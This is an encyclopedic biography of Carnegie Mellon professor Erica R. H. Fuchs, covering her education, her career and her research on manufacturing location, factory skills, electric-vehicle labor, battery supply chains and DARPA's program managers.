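# Erica R. H. Fuchs: education, research and government roles

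## Education at MIT and academic career at Carnegie Mellon

Erica R. H. Fuchs is an engineer and a professor of engineering and public policy at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. She studies how companies develop, commercialize and manufacture new technologies, and how national governments can influence this. In her best-known research, she examines whether moving production abroad changes which technologies a company later develops, and how program managers at DARPA, the US defense research agency, steer new fields. In 2022 and 2023 she directed the National Network for Critical Technology Assessment (NNCTA), a one-year pilot that tested ways to assess the United States' position in technologies essential to its security and prosperity.

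### Three degrees and a year in Beijing

Fuchs's *Curriculum Vitae* (2013) lists three degrees, all from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT): a bachelor's in materials science and engineering (1999), a master's in technology policy (2003) and a doctorate in engineering systems (2006).

Fuchs began her research in the summer of 1997 at the Swedish steelmaker Ovako, where she used optical and electron microscopes to examine inclusions (tiny foreign particles trapped in the metal) in ball-bearing steel. The results appeared in a journal article in 2000. The following summer, at the chemical company Bayer in Cologne, she looked for the cause of microbial corrosion in the plant's steel coolant pipes, work she included in her undergraduate thesis.

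After graduating, she spent 1999–2000 in Beijing as a research fellow at the United Nations Industrial Development Organization. There she started and led field research into which institutional barriers kept state-owned makers of industrial boilers from innovating.

In the summer of 2001, Fuchs interned at Nanogram, a California start-up, where she modeled whether the company's new method for depositing photonic materials (materials for devices that work with light) could compete on cost with existing commercial methods. In 2003, MIT's Technology and Policy Program gave her its prize for the best master's thesis. That July, she presented a comparison of composite car bodies made in the United States and in China, a subject that became half of her doctorate.

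Fuchs wrote her dissertation (Fuchs 2006) under the materials scientist Randolph Kirchain. She examined whether moving production abroad changes which technologies carmakers and optoelectronics firms develop. Optoelectronic devices convert between electrical signals and light, and sit at the ends of the fiber-optic cables that carry internet traffic. She found signs of such a change only in optoelectronics.

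### The name of the doctorate

Accounts of Fuchs's career differ on the field of her PhD. Most list Engineering Systems, but some list Technology, Management and Policy. MIT offered doctorates in both fields, for a time through the same division.

MIT founded its Technology, Management and Policy doctorate in 1991, according to *ESD PhD Program Orientation* (De Weck, 2011), a set of slides for new doctoral students. MIT News reports that the program's founders wanted a new vision of engineering planning and design, and wanted to spread expertise in systems technology and policy through all five of the institute's schools. In 2002, according to the slides, the Engineering Systems Division set up its own PhD with a pilot group of four students and absorbed the older program into it. The new program's first students graduated in 2004.

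The older program's name stayed in use for a time after the division absorbed it. MIT's *Application for Graduate Admission*, a form from the division's years of operation, lists a PhD in Engineering Systems and a PhD in Technology, Management and Policy as separate choices under the division. A student who finished there in 2006 could therefore apparently have held either degree. The MIT library's entry for the dissertation gives the division but not the field, so it does not show which degree was awarded.

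Fuchs's CV gives the discipline of her doctorate as Engineering Systems, which is the best evidence short of a diploma. The biographies on the websites of Carnegie Mellon, the NNCTA and the World Economic Forum agree, but they share so much wording that they probably derive from one text and should count as a single source. The other name, Technology Management and Policy, appears in her CV as part of the name of a conference, the Technology Management and Policy Consortium. She won its prize for best doctoral presentation in 2005, which may have contributed to the confusion.

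De Weck defines engineering systems as systems with a high degree of both technical and social complexity, and people who study them balance quantitative with qualitative arguments. The term describes how Fuchs works, as in her dissertation, which combined engineering cost models with qualitative research on what firms actually decided.

### From postdoctoral fellow to endowed chair

After her doctorate, Fuchs stayed at MIT for a year as a postdoctoral fellow, dividing her time between the Microphotonics Center, which works on light-based components for chips, and the Industrial Performance Center, which studies how industries compete. She developed the technical and economic framework for the photonics industry's 2006 roadmap and advised a master's student on whether silicon photonics (optical devices made with computer-chip materials and methods) could cover its costs. *Changing Paths*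 (Fuchs and Kirchain, 2007), a working paper drawn from the optoelectronics research, has both centers' names on its cover.

She joined Carnegie Mellon in 2007 as an assistant professor in the Department of Engineering and Public Policy (EPP). She had given two invited seminars in the department in 2006, one in March on manufacturing abroad and one in December on DARPA's role in starting new technologies. Her research has since followed these two lines.

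Carnegie Mellon promoted her to associate professor in 2012. She still held that rank in July 2014, when the university announced her *Science* article on manufacturing location and innovation, and she later became a full professor. In September 2024 the College of Engineering named her Kavčić-Moura Professor of Engineering and Public Policy, one of eight new donor-funded chairs that the university announced in *New Endowed Chairs in the College of Engineering*.

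EPP is unusual for an engineering college department because its faculty come from several disciplines and work on public problems in which the technical details matter, such as energy systems, climate change and the fate of new industries. Carnegie Mellon's list of EPP faculty includes an economist with a named chair and, among the emeritus professors, the historian of technology David Hounshell. Fuchs and Hounshell supervised a thesis on a research consortium of semiconductor companies. With the statistician Rebecca Nugent, Fuchs advised a student who built algorithms to tell apart inventors with similar names in patent records, a necessary step before tracking inventors from one employer to the next. She also advised a thesis with Linda Argote and Dennis Epple, of the university's business school, on how a factory learns when it makes many different products.

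Fuchs also holds courtesy appointments in the Department of Materials Science and Engineering and in the Heinz College of Information Systems and Public Policy, which match the fields of her first two degrees. A courtesy appointment is a formal, usually unpaid tie to a department other than the professor's main one.

By 2013 she had created three courses. The first, which she taught with the mechanical engineer Jeremy Michalek, trains students to build a computer model of what a new technology would cost to produce before anyone invests in it on a large scale. In 2008, the course's first year, three students spent their spring break collecting data at a company in China that was commercializing research from the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The company offered each of them a job. By the spring of 2013 the course had nine sponsored projects and nearly fifty students.

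Her second course covers the economics, sociology and political science behind ideas about national innovation. The third, which began in 2011, combined the methods of the other two. Students modeled the technical progress that fuel cells, grid batteries, solar cells and environmental sensors would need to become profitable. Then they asked companies in those industries why they manufactured where they did, and compared the answers with the modeled costs. The federal Science and Technology Policy Institute took part. The following year, the companies Ciena and Kennametal contributed a total of $40,000 and planned to use the students' analyses in their own decisions.

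### Economists, prizes and a journal

In April 2019 the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) appointed Fuchs a research associate in its program on productivity, innovation and entrepreneurship. The NBER is a private nonprofit network of economists, best known for circulating their working papers before publication. The appointment is a selective affiliation, and she remained employed at Carnegie Mellon. According to NBER's *New Research Associates, Faculty Research Fellows Named* (2019), research associates must hold tenure at a North American college or university, and the directors of the bureau's 20 research programs recommend them to the board. Fuchs was one of 14 appointed that month, in a body of about 1,200. None of her degrees is in economics, but her paper with Argote, Epple and their student on learning in a factory had already appeared in the bureau's working paper series.

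SPIE, the international society for optics and photonics, gave Fuchs its "Women in Optics" recognition in 2010. In 2011 she won a CAREER award, the National Science Foundation's main grant for promising junior faculty. It provided $624,517 over five years to study how economic downturns and offshoring affect the direction of technology. Carnegie Mellon's engineering college made her a Dean's Early Career Fellow in 2013, with $10,000 a year in discretionary research funding for three years, and awarded her its Philip L. Dowd Fellowship in 2015.

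Fuchs also received the World Economic Forum's award for 40 scientists under the age of 40 in 2013, though she lists it under 2012. MIT News published *ESD alumna honored by the World Economic Forum* in 2013, the week she received the award at "Summer Davos", the forum's yearly meeting in China. Her own list of talks includes one at that meeting on September 10, 2013. The forum may have selected her in 2012, but neither source explains the difference.

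In April 2014, Fuchs joined the advisory editorial board of *Research Policy*, a leading innovation journal that had published her study of DARPA. Her CV gives April 2017 as the end of her term, but she evidently stayed on or returned, since the National Network for Critical Technology Assessment's *Erica Fuchs*, a profile that postdates the 2022–2023 pilot, still lists her as a member. She also founded the "Rising Stars" best paper award of the Industry Studies Association, a society for researchers who study particular industries closely, and ran the award's first competition in 2013.

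### The Manufacturing Futures Initiative and the Critical Technology Initiative

Fuchs has built two organizations at Carnegie Mellon that reach well beyond her department. The first was the Manufacturing Futures Initiative, where she was founding faculty director. It brought together six of the university's seven schools to help advanced products reach the market and to get more of them made locally. According to the World Economic Forum's *Erica Fuchs*, the initiative used machine learning to speed up commercialization at every stage from invention to production. It is now an endowed institute.

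The second is the Critical Technology Initiative (CTI), which she founded and still directs. Its name has changed. In October 2021 Carnegie Mellon University described an effort she led, titled "National Technology Strategy: Critical Technologies, Supply Chains, and Infrastructure", which drew on faculty from engineering, computer science and the Heinz College. By September 2024 the university was calling it the Critical Technology Strategy Initiative, and the shorter name came into use soon after.

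CTI builds models and other analytical tools for officials and companies that have to decide which technologies to put money into. The decisions are hard because the goals can pull apart: the technology that does most for national security may do little for wages or for a country's trade. Frantz (2025), in *CMU's Critical Technology Institute hosts DARPA fellows*, describes an approach that combines engineering with social science, and a second task next to investment, which is to limit the damage that wars, natural disasters and pandemics do to supply chains. (Despite that headline, CTI is an initiative and not an institute.)

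It is a small organization with its own staff. Kate Whitefoot, an associate professor in EPP, is associate director. The executive director, Michael Starz, is a former US Army infantry officer. ExpertFile's *Michael Starz*, a profile in a directory of experts, lists seven overseas deployments, including Iraq, Afghanistan and Ukraine. The EPP faculty list also includes two research scientists, Jason O'Connor and Daniel Stock, and a deputy chief of staff.

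On June 16, 2025, CTI, whose founder had spent years studying DARPA from the outside, hosted 13 DARPA fellows. The fellows are military officers and early-career government scientists who spend time at the agency to learn how it works. They toured a laboratory that studies how robots and other AI agents can act safely around people, and another that prints human tissue from collagen and living cells. Christophe Combemale, an assistant research professor in EPP, talked to them about how academics choose their problems and what defense grantmakers can do to bring that research closer to military needs.

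Several online biographies of Fuchs are out of date. Carnegie Mellon University's *Erica Fuchs*, her entry in the university's directory of experts, still lists her as director of the NNCTA pilot and dates three of her research grants to December 1969. The newest account, Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon Tackles Global Science Diplomacy in the AI Era*, from May 2026, lists her as director of CTI and Kavčić-Moura Professor in EPP and places the NNCTA in the past. It also reports that she moderated a panel at the World Economic Forum's 2026 meeting in Davos, where the speakers included Nara Lokesh, the technology minister of the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh. She argued there that universities could play a role between governments, with academics in different countries agreeing on the facts about technology and trade before their diplomats negotiate.

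## Research on where products are made, how they are designed and who makes them

Economists have long argued over what happens to jobs and incomes when companies move production abroad. In her thesis, Fuchs asked whether the move also changes which technologies those companies develop, a question earlier theories mostly left out. In the best known of those theories, which the economist Raymond Vernon proposed in the 1960s, rich countries develop a product and make it first, and production moves to poorer countries once the product has matured. Fuchs and her supervisor, Kirchain, considered the reverse effect, in which a factory's location changes what each competing design costs, and so which design a company has reason to improve.

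### Estimating costs step by step

To test the idea, Fuchs needed to know what a design would cost to make in a country where nobody had yet made it. She used a process-based cost model, a spreadsheet that simulates a factory one production step at a time. Fuchs and Kirchain describe a version for optoelectronics in which the user enters 25 figures for each step, including the machine's cycle time, the workers and materials it needs, and its yield (the share of units that come out working).

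The model calculates backward from the finished product. If a factory has to ship 1,000 good units a year and its last two steps each have a yield of 50%, then 2,000 units must enter the last step and 4,000 must enter the step before it. The model then calculates the labor, materials, energy and machines each step needs to process its units. It spreads the price of equipment over ten years and of buildings over 25, with interest, then adds up the yearly costs and divides by the number of good units. To model the same factory abroad, the user replaces the wage, working days, downtime and other local figures.

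Moving production to a place with lower wages can change which of two designs is cheaper, as an example with invented numbers shows. Design A consists of separate parts and costs $40 plus two hours of labor. Design B integrates the parts and costs $60 plus half an hour of labor. At $30 an hour, B is cheaper ($75 versus $100), but at $5 an hour, A is cheaper ($50 versus $62.50). The two cost the same at a wage of about $13 an hour.

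Only labor varies in the example, although downtime, interest rates and material prices also differ between countries. The example also leaves out yield. If half of the B units were defective, each good one would cost $150 at the higher wage, and A would be cheaper in both places.

### Two industries, two results

Fuchs's first case was the car body. Most car bodies are steel, and the emerging alternative was a polymer composite (plastic reinforced with fibers), which needs far fewer parts. Fuchs, Field and colleagues later estimated in *Plastic cars in China?* (2011) that composite bodies could compete for 29% of cars in the United States but only 7% in China, with each country producing for its own market. Demand favored composites more in China than in the United States, but the differences in production outweighed this.

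Location therefore changed the economics of car bodies considerably, but in her thesis Fuchs found no sign that production abroad had changed how the technology developed. *Carnegie Mellon's Erica Fuchs Discusses How Global Redistribution of Manufacturing Is Changing Innovation* (2014), a Carnegie Mellon University press release about her article in *Science*, gives a likely reason. Carmakers sell enough cars to run factories in several regions, and they can design a body in one place and make it in another, so they do not have to choose a single location or design.

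After the telecommunications bubble burst in late 2000, optoelectronics firms came under heavy pressure to cut costs. They had to choose between putting more components on a single chip (monolithic integration) and moving production to low-wage countries in East Asia.

Fuchs and Kirchain published this case in *Management Science* in 2010 as *Design for Location?*. They compared two versions of a device that sends data through optical fiber. Both contain a laser and a modulator, which encodes the data on the laser's beam. The prevailing version has them on separate chips in one package, and the emerging version has both on one chip. Telecommunications customers could use either.

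The 2007 working paper, *Changing Paths*, describes the data in detail. The researchers dealt with 23 companies and conducted over 100 interviews. Sixteen of the companies were component makers that together held more than half of the world market. Ten firms supplied data on making the chips and six on assembling the finished transmitters. Most opened their factories to the researchers, who checked the numbers by comparing the machines, floor space and workers in the model's simulated plant with those in the real one.

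The paper's cost estimates, for a plant making 30,000 devices a year, work out as follows:

| Design and place of production | Cost compared with separate chips made in the US |
|---|---|
| One chip, US | $92 lower |
| Separate chips, developing East Asia | $193 lower |
| One chip, developing East Asia (hypothetical) | $276 lower |

In the United States, integration was 14% cheaper, even though only 2.3% of the integrated devices worked. Packaging, assembly and testing dominate the cost of these devices, and a single chip needs less of all three. But a firm could save about twice as much by keeping the old design and moving production to East Asia.

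The invented example is misleading because low wages alone did not reverse the ranking. In the hypothetical row, which assumes American yields, the integrated design is still cheaper in East Asia, by $83 instead of $92. The ranking reversed because firms could not make the integrated device there, so they were comparing the new design at American costs with the old design at East Asian costs.

Fuchs and Kirchain found several reasons why firms could not move production of the new design. A production line could go days without making a working device, and design engineers had to visit the line several times a day to look for the cause. Workers aligned the lasers partly by hand, a skill that was hard to teach. One firm sent a whole team of American workers to its Asian plant for two weeks to teach it to the workers there, without success. Firms also could not keep a plant in each region, because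 the entire market for the device in 2001 was about 30,000 units, the output of one efficient factory.

An American plant would have had to raise its yield from 2.3% to 3.3%, a 43% improvement, to beat the old design from East Asia at any production volume. Fuchs and Kirchain thought this was possible, but slow and expensive enough to deter firms. They also considered adding a third component, an isolator, which keeps reflected light out of the laser. Even if integrating it cost nothing, a transmitter made in the United States would lose to an East Asian one with a separate isolator if local suppliers there could cut the cost of materials by 35%. Two interviewees at different firms thought that saving was reasonable.

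*Design for Location*, Fuchs and Kirchain's extended abstract of the study, reports that seven of the eight component makers with US headquarters moved production abroad and made the old design there. They call this sensible in the short run but risky in the long run. Telecommunications firms bought thousands of such devices a year, but computer makers might one day buy billions, and would probably need the integrated kind. In her 2017 slides, *Global Manufacturing and the Future of Technology*, Fuchs adds that the only firms that stayed were private or had venture capital or government support.

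### How far the result reaches

The East Asian side of the cost comparison is the weakest. No firm in the study made laser-modulator chips in developing East Asia, so Fuchs and Kirchain estimated the differences from assembly plants. They assumed a wage of $2.60 an hour with benefits, against $15 in the United States, but the $2.60 is an average of very different wages, about $0.57 in mainland China and $4.51 in Taiwan. Yields after moving also varied. One firm needed six months to requalify its product and then did as well as before or better, while others did worse.

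A case study can show that something happens and how, but not how often. This study also covers an unusual industry, in which production is not standardized and the market is too small for two plants. Fuchs and Kirchain recommended studying an industry with neither feature. They also recommended studying Japan, where firms had more incentive to keep production at home and seemed to be ahead in integration. The two Japanese companies among the seven largest component makers did not take part in the study. The telecommunications crash also complicates the findings, because it would probably have reduced spending on new designs wherever firms made their products.

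Yang, Nugent and Fuchs (2016) tested the prediction in *Gains from others' losses* by following the 28 leading US makers of optoelectronic components for telecommunications and the inventors who patented there. Firms that moved production abroad patented less in monolithic integration, as predicted, but more in everything else, which counts against any general claim that offshoring reduces innovation.

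Most of the inventors left for firms outside the industry and stopped working on integration. In *Manufacturing Location & Technology Changes*, Fuchs, Combemale and Whitefoot quote one who joined a computing company's yield group and called it "my first non-optical-electronics job". But an important minority went to a single firm that had kept its production in the United States and later came to dominate the technology. The study shows an association, and firms that already cared less about integration may have been more willing to move production abroad.

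Production abroad can also encourage new technology. In the 2014 press release, Fuchs cited research in which Chinese consumers appeared more willing than others to pay for battery electric cars, and suggested their demand could strengthen the case for making such cars worldwide. She concluded that a policy that helps one industry could harm another.

### Automation, fewer parts and the skills of factory workers

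Researchers can also use the same models to count workers. In her 2017 slides, Fuchs guessed how four kinds of technological change would affect factory jobs. She expected automation to add jobs at the top and bottom of the skill range and integration of components to favor the middle. She guessed that artificial intelligence would add jobs only at the top.

Combemale, Whitefoot and colleagues, including Fuchs and Laurence Ales of Carnegie Mellon's business school, tested the first two in *Not all technological change is equal* (2021). Economists usually measure the combined effect of all the changes in a factory, so opposite effects can cancel out. The group returned to optoelectronics, where competing firms make equivalent devices with different levels of automation and parts consolidation (making several parts as one). Four of the 12 firms they approached supplied data on five designs,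 which made up more than 40% of world output.

For each of 481 production steps, the researchers recorded the usual cost-model inputs and how much dexterity, near vision, and skill in operating and controlling machines an operator needed. They rated these skills on the US Department of Labor's seven-point scale. For dexterity, level 2 is putting coins in a parking meter, and level 6 is assembling the inside of a wristwatch. No task scored above 5.

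They used these data to simulate factories that no firm ran. They isolated the effect of automation by holding the product design constant and replacing workers with machines at particular steps, and the effect of consolidation by holding automation constant and changing the design.

Automation removed mostly moderately difficult jobs, such as picking up and placing components, leaving a larger share of easy and hard ones. Consolidation had the opposite effect. In the simulated factory, moving from low to medium consolidation with little automation cut the number of operators from 228 to 160, and the losses were greatest among jobs with very low or very high requirements. For near vision, consolidation increased demand at levels 2 and 3, where automation reduced it.

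Combemale and colleagues explain this by how easily a company can divide the work. A job requires as much skill as its hardest task. When tasks can be separated, a company can give the easy ones to one worker and the hard ones to another. Consolidation merges some of these tasks into a single task of medium difficulty, in which a mistake costs more.

The results support Fuchs's guesses about the distribution of skills. They do not show whether automation adds jobs overall, because both changes reduced the labor needed per device, but the researchers did not estimate how many more devices firms might sell as a result. The evidence on high consolidation is weaker because no firm was selling such a design yet, so the group had to build it from older data. The study did not cover artificial intelligence.

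The study, however, complicated the earlier work on location. Once the researchers allowed for differences between firms, the cost ranges of the competing designs overlapped, and no design was clearly cheapest. Medium consolidation had also spread more widely around the world than automation. Integration was no longer limited to plants in rich countries, although the most consolidated designs still tended to come from the United States and Japan.

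### Do electric cars need fewer workers?

According to *30% fewer workers for EV assembly: harbinger or myth?* (2025), the claim that electric cars would need 30% less labor to assemble entered public debate in 2017. A Ford executive gave the same figure for labor hours per car. The usual argument is that electric cars are simpler. The bank UBS took apart a gasoline Volkswagen Golf and an electric Chevrolet Bolt, and counted 167 moving and wearing parts in the Golf's powertrain and 35 in the Bolt's. The powertrain is everything that makes a car move, including the battery in an electric one. The question became urgent in September 2023, when the United Auto Workers went on strike, partly over the future of workers who build conventional cars.

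In *The transition to electrified vehicles* (2024), Turner Cotterman, Fuchs, Whitefoot and Combemale counted the labor hours needed at each production step. They argue that part counts are the wrong measure because a part can take seconds or hours to make. They collected data on 252 steps from automakers, suppliers and battery manufacturers, took data on another 78 from published sources, and simulated production of 100,000 powertrains a year.

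A conventional powertrain took 4 to 11 hours of labor to make and an electric one took 15 to 24, depending on how efficient the factory was. The battery accounted for 71% to 85% of the labor for the electric one.

Much therefore depends on the battery figures, which come from few sources. One manufacturer reported 12 hours for the cells in a typical pack. It gave no number for assembling them into a pack but said this took more work, so the researchers cautiously assumed another 12. Experts at an industry conference estimated 150 workers per gigawatt-hour of yearly capacity, or about 22 hours a pack, and 100 workers, or about 14 hours, in a highly automated plant. With BatPaC, a public model from Argonne National Laboratory, the two powertrains came out roughly equal. Cotterman and colleagues think BatPaC assumes better conditions than real factories have, and according to its manual, it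 probably underestimates the number of workers. Still, outsiders cannot check the confidential data behind the larger difference.

Several of the opposing estimates leave out battery cells. One German study did so because Germany made hardly any, which is reasonable for a forecast of German jobs but not for a comparison of the two technologies. Ford's figure concerned car factories, and Cotterman and colleagues did not study final assembly, so both could be right. However, there is some evidence against Ford's claim even for car factories. Michigan Engineering's *Auto plants grew their workforces after transitioning to electric vehicle production* (2024) reports that assembly plants that switched to electric cars employed more workers afterward. Some of the suggested reasons may be temporary, such as the extra labor needed to improve a new manufacturing process.

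More hours of work per car may not help the people who now make engines, because many of the planned battery plants are far from the traditional car-making towns and the work requires different skills. The Economic Policy Institute, a think tank, estimated that the United States could lose 75,000 jobs by 2030 if it did not make electric powertrain parts at home, or gain 150,000 if it did.

### Battery minerals

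Cotterman and colleagues found that the choice of battery chemistry made little difference to labor. Chemistry matters more for the supply of minerals. In *Electric vehicle battery chemistry affects supply chain disruption vulnerabilities* (2024), Anthony Cheng, Fuchs, Valerie Karplus and Jeremy Michalek traced lithium, cobalt, nickel and manganese from mine to battery. They compared two common types of cathode, the battery's positive electrode. One contains nickel, manganese and cobalt, and the other contains iron and phosphate, which are easier to obtain.

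Switching to iron and phosphate avoids relying on a few countries for nickel and cobalt, but it does not reduce dependence on China. The researchers estimated that 92% of iron-phosphate cathodes contain minerals that pass through China, compared with 80% of nickel cathodes. They also found that the risk across the whole supply chain is much larger than at any single stage, so a new mine does little to reduce the risk if its ore is still refined in China.

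In 2025, CTI claimed that US production costs could compete with China's under the right policies. However, Cotterman and colleagues warn that American plants may face strong competition from lower-wage countries if electric powertrains continue to require as much labor as they do now.

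## Research on how governments support new technologies

In the 2000s, DARPA funded research on integrated chips while American optoelectronics firms that had moved production abroad were cutting back on them. The agency has only about 100 program managers and $3 billion a year, and historians credit it with helping to create the internet, the personal computer and the laser. But computer scientists complained that it was no longer "the old DARPA", and some in the press suggested it was dead. Fuchs wanted to know whether they were right. In October 2008 she presented her results at a forum titled "Does DARPA Still Effectively Spur U.S. Technological Innovation?", held at the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank.

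### How program managers steer a field

The complaints were about Tony Tether, who became DARPA's director in 2001. Fuchs describes his changes in *Rethinking the Role of the State in Technology Development* (2010). Universities' share of DARPA's funding fell by nearly half, while the total stayed the same. Projects had to meet fixed technical targets, typically within six to nine months, to keep their funding. Many programs stopped accepting universities and start-ups as lead contractors, so universities and start-ups had to join teams led by established companies.

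Similar changes had happened before. George Heilmeier, the director in the 1970s, had also insisted on milestones, while Jack Ruina, in the early 1960s, had put scientific merit ahead of immediate military use. Fuchs therefore looked for what had stayed the same throughout.

Fuchs studied one part of DARPA, the Microsystems Technology Office, and four technologies for improving computer chips. DARPA had funded silicon-germanium and strained silicon in the 1990s, and chipmakers later adopted both. Under Tether, DARPA funded chip stacking and integrated photonics. Between September 2006 and October 2008, Fuchs conducted 50 interviews with DARPA staff, professors, start-ups and the five established microprocessor companies. She also used their CVs to see who had published or patented together, and spent three hours watching a team work toward its next round of DARPA funding.

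Her account centers on the program manager, a scientist or engineer who joins DARPA from a university, a company or another part of government, usually for three to five years. Program managers ask military officers what they need and researchers what might be possible. One told Fuchs how his work on silicon-germanium began. Jason Woo of the University of California, Los Angeles, showed him a graph with two data points, which suggested that the share of germanium changed an important electrical property of the material. "Two dots don't make a program", the program manager said. Woo faxed him a third the next day and got a small grant. The program manager also called Bernard Meyerson at IBM, who was already working on the same idea, and gave him about $2 million.

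At that stage, the program manager may have been the only person who knew about all this work, because leading scientists tend to guard their early results. Meyerson and another grantee, the start-up founder Eugene Fitzgerald, never published or patented together, but DARPA required them to present their research to each other at workshops.

DARPA's support also made it easier to get money elsewhere. A professor told Fuchs that the National Science Foundation usually funds new ideas after DARPA does. The program manager said DARPA's backing gave IBM the confidence to spend its own money. DARPA did not intend to support the technology indefinitely, and he considered IBM's investment the tipping point.

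Program managers sometimes funded competing solutions. For chips built on a film of silicon over an insulator, one manager paid IBM to work on thick films and Lincoln Laboratory, a research center at MIT, to work on thin ones, and both succeeded.

Fuchs found the same steps before and after 2001, but with different participants:

| Step | 1992–2001 | 2001–2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a direction | Talks with officers and researchers, meetings of leading scientists | Same methods |
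| Funding related work | Leading scientists at separate institutions | Teams of companies, start-ups and universities, usually under an established company |
| Sharing results | Workshops for scientists | Workshops for competing companies and their partners |
| Giving ideas credibility | With other public funders and large companies | Within an industry split among many firms |
| Ending support | Companies continue at their own expense | Teams plan the handover in a final phase |

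Fuchs thought DARPA's later arrangement was useful because it could get chipmaking firms to coordinate. Many companies had cut back their research laboratories, and chipmaking now involved so many separate firms that none could change the industry's direction alone. In a program on optical links within chips, for example, the DARPA program manager required every team to use methods compatible with existing chip factories. An interviewee at an established company said the company could not plan more than six months ahead without someone taking a longer view.

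DARPA's way of working had therefore survived, but the study cannot show whether its results were as good as before. The technologies from the 1990s had already reached production when Fuchs chose them, those from the 2000s were unfinished, and she included no clear failures. Her findings also partly support the academic critics, because individual scientists with an untested idea had fewer ways to get DARPA funding. MIT's Microphotonics Center, where she had been a postdoctoral fellow, paid for part of the research, and MIT professors led two of the groups in the optical program.

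### Neither the market nor picking winners

Fuchs calls this mechanism embedded network governance. Program managers are "embedded" because they come from the research community and stay in constant contact with it. They influence technology by changing which researchers know about each other's work and which ones work together. Fuchs also calls the mechanism "bottom-up governance" in *Cloning DARPA Successfully*, an article for the magazine *Issues in Science and Technology*.

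Fuchs presents DARPA's approach as an alternative to two familiar policies. One is to rely on the market. The government may subsidize research or cut taxes on it, but it lets companies choose the direction. The other is to pick winners by committing to a particular technology. DARPA's program managers influence the direction of research, but they get their ideas from researchers, often support several solutions to one problem, and expect companies to pay for the work that follows. One program manager who was funding six teams said he did not know which approach, if any, would succeed.

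But program managers still decide which problems and people to fund. If other funders follow their choices, a researcher DARPA turns down may struggle to find support elsewhere. One professor told Fuchs that DARPA "plays a huge role in selecting key ideas". Another complained at a conference that the companies at DARPA's workshops were "all doing the same thing".

Fuchs replies that companies may need to agree on a direction before any of them can make progress. Her examples of competing teams also show that officials do not have to bet on a single technology. Even so, officials could still narrow the range of ideas too early. It seems fairer to say that DARPA picks problems and people and puts off choosing between solutions.

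### The ARPA model and its imitators

Other parts of the US government wanted their own versions of DARPA. The Department of Homeland Security set one up in 2002, and the intelligence agencies followed in 2006. Congress authorized ARPA-E, the version for energy, in 2007 and first funded it in 2009.

The National Academies, which advise the government on science, published a review of ARPA-E in 2017. Fuchs and Pierre Azoulay, a professor at MIT's business school, sat on the review committee, and Anna Goldstein and Michael Kearney were consultants. The four then wrote *Funding Breakthrough Research*, which discusses what defines the ARPA model and where it should work. It was released as an NBER working paper in 2018 and became a book chapter in 2019.

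They identify four elements:

- **Flexible organization.** The agency is independent of its department's other research offices, has few layers of management, and can hire outside the usual civil service rules.
- **Program design by program managers.** At ARPA-E this can take 18 months of a three-year contract, so each program manager typically creates one program. A 2010 program on electricity storage required a projected cost of $100 per kilowatt-hour, which became the industry's usual benchmark.
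- **Freedom to choose projects.** Program managers do not have to follow the scores of outside reviewers.
- **Active management.** Researchers report every quarter, and program managers can change a project's goals and budget or cancel it.

Program managers' freedom to choose projects matters because reviewers tend to mark down unfamiliar ideas. Goldstein and Kearney found that about half of the projects ARPA-E funded between 2009 and 2015 would have been rejected if the agency had ranked proposals by average reviewer score alone. This shows that program managers used their freedom, but not that they chose better projects than the ranking would have.

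Active management is harder to defend, because Azoulay's earlier research found that biomedical scientists do better when they can choose their own direction. Those funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, which gives them that freedom, published more high-impact papers than similar scientists whose government grants had set aims. Azoulay and colleagues answer that in the ARPA model the program manager explores instead, by designing the program and choosing a varied set of projects. They also suspect that the four elements work best together and that an agency that copied only some of them would get disappointing results, but nobody had tested this.

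The model suits some fields better than others. It needs a mission with measurable goals, so Fuchs and her coauthors doubt it would work for the government's BRAIN Initiative, because nobody can measure how well scientists understand the brain. The technology should exist but still be at an early stage, with a lot of room to improve. There should also be obstacles to bringing good ideas to market. In energy, a new device often needs a lot of capital and has to compete with established suppliers from the start. Such obstacles are smaller in drug development, where large companies regularly buy start-ups with promising drugs.

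The economist David Mowery argued that DARPA also owes its success to having a single customer, the military. If so, ARPA-E would be at a disadvantage, since the government is not the main buyer of energy technology. Azoulay and colleagues reply that the military now buys only a small share of many technologies it needs, including microprocessors, and that DARPA has found ways to influence them anyway. They think a clear mission matters more. Mowery's objection still has some force, since they also list getting inventions to market as a major challenge where there is no public customer, and the National Academies committee concluded that ARPA-E's program for doing so should be "reconceptualized".

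Copying the model is also risky because it depends heavily on a few talented people. They leave after a few years, often before anyone knows whether their programs worked, so it is hard to hold them accountable or to preserve the agency's culture. Researchers also have to trust them with confidential ideas. In her slides *ARPA* (2019), Fuchs also lists the scale of funding as a problem when technologies depend on one another.

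Such an agency's success is also hard to judge. A project may last three years, but a new kind of battery could take decades to affect the market. One great success can justify many failures, but these are too rare to measure in the time Congress has to decide on a budget. Azoulay and colleagues suggest that agencies experiment with the length of program managers' terms, the frequency of reviews and the size of grants.

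They see ARPA agencies as an addition to other research funding. Breznitz, Ornston and Samford (2018) compared eight innovation agencies, including DARPA and agencies in Singapore and Chile, and also argue that different designs suit different strategies.

### The end of Moore's law

The technologies in the DARPA study were attempts to keep up with Moore's law. In 1965 Gordon Moore, later a co-founder of Intel, observed that the number of components on a chip was growing exponentially, and the industry worked for decades to maintain that pace. In a 2018 article in *Nature Electronics*, Fuchs, David Hounshell and their former doctoral student Hassan Khan examined what happens when the industry can no longer maintain it. Khan's thesis, *Scaling Moore's Wall* (2017), covers the same subject at length.

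From the 1970s, chips improved mainly because companies kept shrinking the same kind of silicon transistor, the tiny switch that does the computing. For about three decades, smaller transistors were also faster and used less power. In the early 2000s, the industry began to reach the limits of its materials because some layers had become so thin that current leaked through them. New materials kept progress going for a while, but at a growing cost. According to the Stanford Emerging Technology Review (2025), the cost per transistor began to level off around 2012.

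Experts had been predicting the end of this progress since the 1960s, and had always been wrong. Khan discusses these false alarms but thinks that this time the industry needs a new switch, made of something other than silicon. He argues that companies might not develop one themselves, partly because it would take basic research, which has largely moved out of their laboratories. A new device could also make much of their expertise less valuable, from the design of chips to the software that runs on them, and nobody knows which device would succeed. In the 2018 article, Khan, Hounshell and Fuchs add that companies can profit in the short term from chips specialized for particular tasks, and they call for more public research money.

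In the mid-2000s, semiconductor companies and state governments began funding university research on new devices through the Nanoelectronics Research Initiative. By the end of 2017, neither the initiative nor anyone else had found a successor.

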